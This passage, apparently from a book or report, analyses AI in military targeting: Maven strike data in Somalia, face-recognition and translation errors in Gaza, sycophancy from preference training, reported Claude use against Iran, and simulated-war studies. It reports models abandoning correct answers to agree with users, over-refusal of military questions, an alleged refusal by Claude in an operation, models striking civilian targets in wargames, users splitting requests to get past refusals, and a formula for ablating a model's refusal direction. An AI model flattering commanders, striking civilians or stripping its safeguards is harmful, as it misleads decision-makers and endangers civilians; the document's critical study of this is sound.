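Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the results, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. The third row and last column are derived from its figures.

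| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. That part of the increase is also uncertain, because chance alone could easily produce the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 if those figures mean nine of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

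Shabibi considers the rise in the number of strikes consistent with one of Maven's aims, which was to find more targets faster. But the timing suggests that at least part of the increase had other causes. President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in 2017, and SpaceWar reports that US strikes surged that April, eight months before Maven arrived. The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Contractors also took on more of the work.

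Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each one. Comparing April to December 2017 with the following two years would be fairer, since the looser rules applied throughout. But the earlier period would then include fewer strikes, so chance would affect the comparison even more.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars draws on official statements, local news, photographs, videos, social media and leaked or released military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign, counting only confirmed cases and those with fair evidence. The two minimums in the new study add up to 104 for just four years, so the study must use different data or a different standard of evidence.

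The American count is far lower, at five confirmed civilian deaths, and it has been revised. The military first said a strike on 1 April 2018 had killed five members of the armed group al-Shabaab and no civilians. A year later it said the strike had killed four fighters and two civilians, and blamed a reporting error.

Researchers would at least need to know which strikes relied on Maven to separate its effect from other factors. Shabibi says this information is classified. The military may not even have a record of it. After an American official said that strikes in Iraq in February 2024 had used AI to help identify targets, a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used it. One of those strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, whose death the military accepted as unintentional. The Independent's *‘We want to use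 it for everything’* (2026) identifies him as the first civilian killed in strikes that officials had acknowledged as AI-assisted.

Even with a complete record, it would be hard to isolate Maven's effect on civilian harm. If commanders used it mostly in crowded places, or mostly where they had little other intelligence, those strikes might have harmed more civilians than others even without it.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but the same figures cannot show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no supporting data. Palantir replaced Google partway through the period the figures cover, at the earliest.

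The low accuracy figures from Manson's book are for new terrain and don't establish how accurate Maven was in Somalia. Maven's developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so distribution shift may have been milder there than elsewhere. Manson gives a different reason for concern. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than more prominent wars, and she writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower. Presumably they were lower only for the Americans, since a mistaken strike was just as dangerous for Somalis.

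### Google Photos at the checkpoint

Israeli military intelligence used a consumer product, Google Photos, in Gaza without retraining it. Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that military intelligence units, including Unit 8200, were running a face-recognition programme there. Her sources were mostly anonymous intelligence officers. The main software came from the Israeli company Corsight, but the officers said it performed poorly on grainy footage and partly hidden faces. They therefore uploaded a database of known people to Google Photos and used its search function to find matches. One officer said Google Photos matched faces better when only a small part was visible.

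Face recognition works much like WeChat's look-alike system. A network turns each face into an embedding, and the software treats two faces as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. Google Photos uses this to group a family's pictures by person. Google told the Times that the product does not identify unknown people in photographs. That is true of an ordinary album, but officers who upload a photograph with a name attached supply the identity themselves.

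A long watch list makes false matches much more likely. If the chance that two different people's faces match is f, and the list has N people on it, then a stranger's chance of matching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in a million, a stranger has a 0.002% chance of being falsely matched to someone in an album of 20 relatives. Against a list of 10,000 suspects the chance is 1%, so if 100,000 people who are not on the list walk past a camera, the software will wrongly match about 1,000 of them. If 50 real suspects also walk past and the software recognises 40, only about 4% of its matches are correct. These numbers are invented, and poor footage would raise f. A company can tolerate more false matches in an album because the owner notices and removes wrong faces. Google Photos users cannot set the cut-off for a match,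 but the officers said they kept Corsight because they could customise it.

One officer told the Times that the programme had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. The article also describes what happened to Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet, when he passed through a checkpoint with his family in November 2023. Soldiers called him out by his full name and took him away blindfolded. He says they beat him during two days of detention before letting him go. Intelligence officials said that face recognition had identified him and that he was on a list of wanted people. He denied any link to Hamas.

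The software apparently got his name right, so if his denial is true, the error must be in the list, and no test of face matching would have found it. The Times described people being identified and detained. No known public record links a Google Photos match to an airstrike.

### One word for payment and for a weapon part

Speech models used in military intelligence also have to process recordings that differ from their training data. OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used transcription model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, nearly two thirds of it in English. An intercepted call from Gaza may be in a Palestinian dialect that differs from the formal Arabic of news broadcasts. Ordinary telephone lines also cut off the higher frequencies that help distinguish consonants, and callers who suspect someone is listening use code words. Developers can fine-tune a speech model on transcribed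 calls, but they need people who know the dialect to write the transcripts.

The usual measure of quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number left out, I the number added and N the number actually spoken. One wrong word in a 40-word call gives an error rate of 2.5%, which is excellent for captions. The formula counts every word equally, so a mistake in a greeting counts as much as a mistake that turns a harmless remark into a remark about weapons.

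Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke of the Associated Press investigated Israel's use of American commercial AI in February 2025. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. Staff could then check the results against the military's own targeting systems. Microsoft's internal data also showed that the military made heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models, but didn't show which OpenAI models it used. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

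An intelligence officer described an error in machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. The Arabic word for "payment" also means the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software once chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. The officer happened to be there and caught it. He said that people who had only talked about payments could otherwise have ended up on target lists.

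A translation model trained on ordinary text would more likely make the opposite mistake and write "payment" where a fighter meant the weapon, because payments come up far more often in such text. Fine-tuning on military intercepts could reverse that tendency, but the officer's account does not identify the software or how it was trained, so the error can't be attributed with certainty to an American commercial model.

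The same investigation reports that the system also wrongly identified at least 1,000 students as potential militants. They were listed in a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" because they were due to sit exams in one part of Gaza. The officer said that the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in their files, and that he caught this mistake as well.

OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can also produce text that nobody spoke, sometimes including violent language, which matters when it is used on intercepted calls. Whisper predicts likely words from the sound and from the words it has already written, so it can continue fluently through noise or silence. An invented sentence may read perfectly well, so it may not prompt a checker to go back to the recording, as an oddly worded mistranscription often does. No public evidence establishes whether Whisper has invented text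 in Israeli intelligence work.

Neither the mistranslated word nor the exam list is known to have led to a strike. The officer said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on faulty translations, but did not say what resulted. The Israeli military told the AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. That rule would catch many errors if the reviewer listened to the original recording, but doing so took an extra step. A person had already checked the grenade grip translation and missed the mistake.

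## Chat models trained on user approval and used to rank targets

Unlike speech and image models, chat models learn partly from which answers people like, and people may like an answer without having any way of knowing whether it is right. In 2026, news organisations reported that the US military was using one such model, Anthropic's Claude, in its targeting work against Iran.

### How approval becomes a training signal

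A chat model starts as a program that predicts the next word in a vast collection of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, since it may well continue a question with more questions. Preference training adjusts it towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). After some training on example answers written by people, it goes like this:

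1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r that predicts the raters' choices.
4. They train the chat model to write answers with a high r.

The reward model learns from this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

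If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose answer a. A difference of 3 raises that to 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so r is not the probability that an answer is true.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model:

objective = average r − β × drift

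Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In theory, the best solution is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r / β), then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

If two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and 60% of raters prefer that one, its reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the model originally wrote each answer half the time and β is 0.1, training it to the theoretical optimum would make it write the agreeable answer 98% of the time. The effect can be smaller in practice, because real training stops short of that optimum and developers can tell raters to mark flattery down.

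Developers also train chat models on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers without anyone's approval, but no comparable check exists for whether a list of targets is in the right order.

### Where approval meets engagement

A feed selects from existing posts by predicting what a reader will do, while a chat model writes the answer itself. Its raters are often paid workers who follow written guidelines and read each answer before judging it. Approval is a better proxy for quality than attention, because people linger over posts they despise but a rater is unlikely to prefer an answer for being infuriating. However, approval still measures a person's reaction, which is only as good as that person's knowledge of the subject.

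The two objectives become more alike when a company trains on its own users' reactions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

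The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update. A trial that measured user approval was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because many users liked it.

### What officials and unnamed sources describe

The clearest description of a chat model ranking targets comes from an unnamed US defence official who spoke to MIT Technology Review. According to the excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), staff might give a list of possible targets to a generative AI system that the Pentagon was introducing for classified work, then ask it to analyse the information and prioritise the targets, considering factors such as where aircraft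 currently are. People would vet the recommendations. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok could "in theory" be the models used. The official described a possible use, so the account does not establish that anyone had ranked real targets this way.

Claude was built into Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the system, reported that Maven was helping with real-time targeting and target prioritisation in Iran, according to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Post as also saying that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds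 for a strike.

These descriptions are of Maven as a whole, which includes much other software besides Claude. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* likewise describes how commanders can use "the combined system" to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports after an attack. Claude's training could have affected the order of the targets if Claude weighed them against each other. If it only turned a request into a database search and wrote up the results, its training would have affected the wording more than the order.

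According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish retelling, the BBC's unnamed sources said analysts used Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. The sources said the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

Other reports confirm that the military used Claude but give less detail about how. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles among Claude's uses. Two unnamed sources confirmed to CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). Reuters, as summarized in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026), had one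 unnamed source and could not determine how Claude was used. In the first days of the war, The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) could say only that the military had "likely" accessed Claude through Palantir's platforms.

A source told CBS News that targeting remained human-driven. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on the record that AI was not picking the targets, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. That is compatible with the other accounts, since a model can rank a list from which a person then picks. CBS could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school in Minab, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

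The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use, but accounts conflict on when. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. It adds that an official announced the end of all use on 5 October. Michael spoke under his own name but had an interest in presenting the change as smooth. The BBC's sources had less obvious reason to misstate the date, but most readers cannot judge how much they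 knew.

Sankar said the department now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Their makers all use some form of preference training, so changing suppliers does not remove the problem.

Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster". His reported remarks include no measure of accuracy. Maven users may well have preferred ChatGPT because it was more accurate, but ChatGPT users also liked the GPT-4o update. If an army chooses the models its staff like, it selects for user approval after the company has already trained for it.

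### An Iran-linked user and American ships

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user with links to Iran who had Claude collect and analyse public information to recommend targets among US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user wrote software to compile targeting handbooks. The material included the identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, a list of websites that exposed naval movements, and a roster of American personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. The user also had Claude research known security flaws in equipment used aboard ships.

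Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities. Its description of the case does not link the handbooks to an attack or show how good the recommendations were. Only Anthropic can see the conversations, and it has an interest in appearing vigilant, although admitting that its product helped an enemy of the United States also reflects badly on it.

Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told CBS News that the Iranians were using AI to improve methods they already had (*AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*). The list is consistent with her account, since a patient analyst could have compiled most of it by hand.

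In another case in Anthropic's report, a user in China had Claude write software that ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability and identified which to suppress first. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Claude wrote the ranking program rather than ranking the targets itself, so a tendency to please would have affected the rules in the code, which an engineer can at least read.

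### Agreement as false confirmation

Commanders' questions usually contain assumptions. For example, "Which of these buildings is the command post?" assumes that one of them is. A model that tends to agree with users may pick a building and give reasons for the choice, even when none of them fits.

Aaron Fanous and colleagues measured a related weakness in *SycEval* (2025). They put mathematical and medical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then challenged the answers. The models gave way in 58% of cases. In 44% of cases they moved to a correct answer, which is arguably what a user would want, and in 15% they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Challenges that cited a source were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer. An officer who says "signals intelligence puts him there" is also citing a source, though extending the result from medical questions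 to targeting is an inference.

Newer models have also shown this fault. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered competition math problems so that the statements to prove were false. GPT-5, which did best of the models they tested, still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Companies have released several generations of models since then, and the versions inside Maven may behave better or worse.

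Sycophancy makes a model's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a commander is 70% sure that a building is a command post. If a checker says yes to 90% of real command posts and 10% of other buildings, a yes multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to 95%. A sycophantic model given the commander's view might answer yes for 90% of real command posts and 60% of other buildings. Its yes multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 78%. A commander who treats the two answers alike will be 95% sure when the evidence supports only 78%.

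Users find sycophancy hard to notice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more. The questions concerned personal conflicts, and officers trained to look for contrary evidence might react differently.

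Work routines can make this problem worse. One unnamed official told Vincent that he won't accept any staff product that has not been through AI at least once. He was referring to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chat platform, not Maven. If his staff give the model a finished draft and ask for improvements, it starts from their conclusion and may improve only the wording.

A model can also adopt its user's definition of an enemy. Anthropic describes a Chinese state security bureau that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The resulting reports presented Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. This is more obedience to an instruction than strict sycophancy. In targeting, it could have much the same effect as Lavender's loosely labelled training data, except that it requires only a sentence in a prompt.

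The same willingness can be useful. Another user in China, who was drafting a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon, had Claude criticize each draft as a hostile expert and used the criticism to improve the next one. A targeting staff could do the same, or give the model the same file twice with opposite assumptions. If the model agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either assumption.

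### Fluent answers without calibrated confidence

A chat model can write "85% likely", but staff cannot rely on that number in the earlier cut-off formula unless someone has tested the model's calibration.

There is some evidence that training after the first stage damages calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before the later training and 7.4 points after it. Preference training was only part of the later training, and the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

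In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way developers score models. They argue that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses. OpenAI's accompanying article gives results for two of its models on short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from those results.

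| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, when it answered | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but far lower with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. With the earlier illustrative penalty of 20 points for a wrong attack, both models would score much higher by answering no questions. The questions were deliberately hard and both models are small, so their error rates are little evidence about Maven's. The scoring problem carries over more easily, because a staff that counts the useful targets a model proposes but not the bad ones is rewarding it for guessing.

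Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 95%, the penalty is 19 points. The same ratio links a cut-off to the harms of error in targeting. An army would have difficulty applying this penalty, because for many strikes nobody knows whether the model's answer was wrong.

Fluency makes poor calibration harder to detect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues' *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The study tested civilians, so applying its findings to military staff is an inference, but a reasonable one. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) argues that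 false but persuasive analysis makes commanders and analysts more likely to accept a recommendation, especially under the pressure of war.

The one-page reports that the BBC's sources described need particular care. An analyst can see that an image is blurred, but a superior who reads only "vehicle consistent with a missile launcher at the northern entrance" cannot tell whether the image was blurred or sharp. Staff could require each report to include the original image and the main reason for doubt.

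### Refusals and restraint

Companies also train chat models to refuse some requests. This makes sense for a public product because the company does not know who is asking, and a question about explosives could come from a teenager. An artillery officer may need to ask the same question for work.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often language models refuse legitimate military questions. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the questions, and EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for the military, put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The worst model refused 98.2% of them outright. Some models also deflected, replying without answering the question, in up to 21.3% of cases. The worst result does not describe the typical model, and EdgeRunner gains from high figures because it sells an alternative.

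US officials allege that a refusal by Claude endangered a military operation and its personnel. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), an article about a court ruling in the dispute with Anthropic, reports that the administration accused the company of triggering Claude's internal safeguards in connection with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. This is one side's accusation in a lawsuit, and the article does not say what Claude was asked to do.

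Refusals also do little to stop people who disguise what they want. In one Iranian hacking case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. In China, a police academic whom Claude had refused tried again and obtained a list of ten private citizens to place under control. This is a problem for an army, because a model may refuse a lawful user who states his purpose plainly and help a hostile one who hides it.

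An army that has a model's weights can remove the refusals. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed how in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They examined 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction in the model's internal numbers that largely controlled whether it refused. If x is the list of numbers at some point in the network and d is that direction, with length 1, the edit is

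x′ = x − (x · d) d

This subtracts the part of x that points along d, and the model then answers most requests it used to refuse. EdgeRunner applied a method of this kind to a military version of an open OpenAI model. The model's answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its results on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%.

The edit is crude because one direction controls many kinds of refusal. Removing the refusal to discuss a mortar's range can also remove the refusal to plan an attack on a fighter's children. Testing the model only on legitimate questions won't reveal the second loss, because a model that answers everything gets full marks. The edited model may still be able to explain distinction and proportionality when asked, but it won't refuse a request because it violates them.

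How much protection those refusals offered is debatable. A model trained for the public learns to be cautious about violent subjects in general, not to apply the law of war, so it may refuse a question meant to reduce civilian harm, such as how far a bomb's fragments travel. Commanders and lawyers are responsible for refusing unlawful attacks anyway, and Anthropic's terms for government users required humans to make decisions on military targets, according to CBS News. But a timely refusal could make a hurried officer reconsider. An army that wants to keep that benefit has to test for it separately, with unlawful requests that the model should still decline.

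### The same list in a different order

A chat model given a whole list of targets at once processes it as one piece of text, so an item's position can affect its rank. X's published feed code avoids this by preventing candidate posts from influencing each other's scores.

Suppose a model scores a radar 7.0, a missile launcher 6.8, a fuel depot 6.6 and a bridge 5.0, and adds 0.5 to whichever target comes first. These numbers are invented, and a real model does not store its preferences this neatly.

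| Order in which staff enter the list | Order the model returns |
|---|---|
| Radar, launcher, depot, bridge | Radar, launcher, depot, bridge |
| Depot, bridge, launcher, radar | Depot, radar, launcher, bridge |
| Bridge, radar, depot, launcher | Radar, launcher, depot, bridge |

In the second row, the depot goes from third to first, although nothing about the targets has changed. The bridge stays last even when staff enter it first, because the bonus is too small to make up the difference. Position therefore matters most among targets of similar value, where a commander is also most likely to want advice.

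In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge pairs of answers to 80 questions, one from ChatGPT itself and one from a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. By choosing which answer came first, they could make the weaker model win on 66 of the 80. Bryan Guan and colleagues reported in *The Order Effect* (2025) that shuffling the input still made commercial models less accurate on several tasks, and that including worked examples in the prompt helped only partly. Both studies used civilian material, so applying their results to target lists is an inference. But the order effect comes from how the models process text, so a change of subject is unlikely to remove it.

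Entries in a military database may be listed simply in order of arrival or alphabetically by district. If staff have time to review only the top of the model's list, that arbitrary order could determine which targets they examine.

A staff can easily check whether the order of the list affects the model's ranking. It should first run the list several times in the same order, because chat models usually choose their words with some randomness and may give different rankings anyway. Then it can shuffle the list and see whether the rankings vary more. In *Found in the Middle* (2023), Raphael Tang and colleagues used shuffling to reduce the effect of order. They shuffled a list repeatedly, had the model rank each version, and combined the results into the ranking that disagreed least with all of them. This evens out the effect of position, but it doesn't correct for a target that the model overrates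 wherever it appears.

Staff could instead have the model compare every pair of targets in both orders. This takes n × (n − 1) comparisons for n targets, which is 90 for ten targets and 999,000 for a thousand.

Part of the task in the defence official's example doesn't need a chat model. Ordinary scheduling software can calculate how far each aircraft is from each target and whether it has the fuel to get there, and it can be written to give the same answer whatever order the list is in. The public accounts of Maven do not establish whether it uses such software for these calculations.

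## Tests of chat models in simulated targeting

Shuffling a list shows whether a model ranks its items consistently, but not whether it would recommend bombing a hospital. No public error rates are known for chat models in Maven or similar systems. Researchers have instead put commercial models in charge of invented countries at war and recorded what the models attacked.

### Ninety simulated wars

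*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured which targets OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 selected in simulations. Drinkall adapted the design and code of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which measured how far models escalate a crisis.

Each simulation has six invented nations, all run by the same model. One of them, Oceana, opens the war with a surprise missile and air attack on its neighbour Eastland. The war lasts 14 days, and each day goes like this:

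1. Every nation receives a briefing with a description of all six nations, a summary of events so far and the number of the day.
2. It explains its reasoning in under 30 words and picks up to three actions from a fixed list. It can also send any number of messages.
3. A language model with a different prompt sums up the consequences, which go into the next day's briefing.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The scenarios differed only in the region's name.

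Half of the 30 actions on the list are strikes. Five hit military targets, such as an airbase or a warship. Five hit dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military: a bridge, a telecom hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station. The other five hit a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential part of a city.

Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, from 5 deaths for the bridge to 221 for the residential area. The harm score is the average over those strikes:

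mean harm score = sum of casualty values / number of dual-use and civilian strikes

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean harm score, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean harm score, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

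Across all three models, the harm score rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. The share of days with any civilian strike rose from 2.5% to 25.3%.

Llama was more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to strike civilians at all, and this difference is probably not due to chance. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could easily be. Region made no clear difference to civilian strikes, although Gemini hit dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

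Strikes on civilians came in clusters. Llama's average works out to about 104 strikes in the 20 simulations where it attacked civilians, and Gemini's to 27 in five, so both models made roughly five per simulation in which they attacked civilians at all. The models differed mainly in how often they began attacking civilians, which a single average per model doesn't show.

Six nations with three actions a day can take up to 252 actions in a simulation. If they used them all and chose at random, they would hit about 43 civilian targets, because five of the 29 actions other than messages are civilian strikes. Even Llama made fewer than four. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but that is a poor standard because the rule against striking them allows no exceptions.

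### What the prompts offered

Drinkall's prompts made the model its nation's decision authority, told it to consider that nation's objectives and asked it to treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. They set no score to win and did not mention the law of war. Every day, the model received a description of Oceana as seeing military dominance as the clearest path to security. A model trained to please its users may simply play the aggressor role it was given.

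The prompts also mention simulated resources, which is evidence that the war was not real. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that human players also escalate further in abstract, computer-assisted wargames, which hide the ethical consequences of conflict. He acknowledges that a list in which 15 of the 30 actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he did not test a different list.

However, a model that chose a civilian target had not mistaken it for a military one. The list plainly labels the civilian options, such as "Civilian Hospital", and their descriptions mention civilian casualties or the loss of schooling or emergency care but no military gain.

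The casualty values are much less reliable. For each kind of target, Drinkall searched a database of armed conflict from 2015 to 2024 and averaged the three deadliest events he could clearly identify. The three hospital events killed 471, 100 and 60 people, for an average of 210. Without the deadliest one, the value would be 80. One event in Congo counts towards both the port and the telecom hub. The refugee camp's value is 86 in the main text but 64 in the appendix, and the main text includes a commercial airport that is missing from the list of actions.

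The harm score mostly reflects which kinds of target the models picked. Drinkall describes it as the civilian harm a model is willing to tolerate, but the prompts and action descriptions he published contain no casualty values, so the models were not accepting or rejecting a number of deaths. The score can also fall as the harm grows. One strike on the residential area scores 221, but if the nations also hit 20 bridges, the expected deaths rise to 321 and the score drops to 15. Drinkall says the values are only good for comparing models. The rise in the share of days with a civilian strike does not depend on these values, and is better evidence that the models' behaviour got worse as the wars went on.

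No people played the same scenario, so the study cannot show whether officers would have done better. The models tested are also outdated, since all three companies have released newer ones.

### The same question five times

Newer tests have many more runs, but most concern escalation rather than targeting. The largest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied by country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

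In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state to hold back, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini was the most likely both to recommend no escalation (58%) and to recommend using nuclear weapons (1.9%), which an average level of aggression would not show.

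All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give the same answer all five times on only about 44% of prompts, since 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. But if that rate applied to every prompt, at least four of the five answers would agree on 84% of them, and the actual figure was 67%. The models' answers must have been consistent on some prompts and nearly evenly split on others. The test can't separate randomness from the effect of reordering the options, because both changed on every run.

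An officer who asks once sees only one of those answers, with nothing to mark it as one that the model might not repeat.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that this may be strategically appropriate, but their scenarios have no correct answers to check it against. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when given extra sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the option of a nuclear strike.

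### Wars with a known last day

Drinkall's study cannot show why attacks on civilians became more common. The nations may have been retaliating, or the model may have been continuing a pattern in a history that contained more and more strikes. The countdown is another possible cause, because every briefing to the nations stated which of the 14 days it was.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games in which states could go to war. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 81% when more states took part. When the models were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. When the players could communicate, 42.5% did. GPT-5 went to war most often, in 96% of its games.

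A model that goes to war under a known deadline may be following textbook game theory correctly. Players cooperate partly because they will meet again. In the last round they no longer have that reason, so nobody expects cooperation then, which removes the reason for it in the round before, and so on back to the start. This logic can still produce terrible advice, because a real country has to live with its neighbours after the deadline, whereas nothing happens after a simulation ends.

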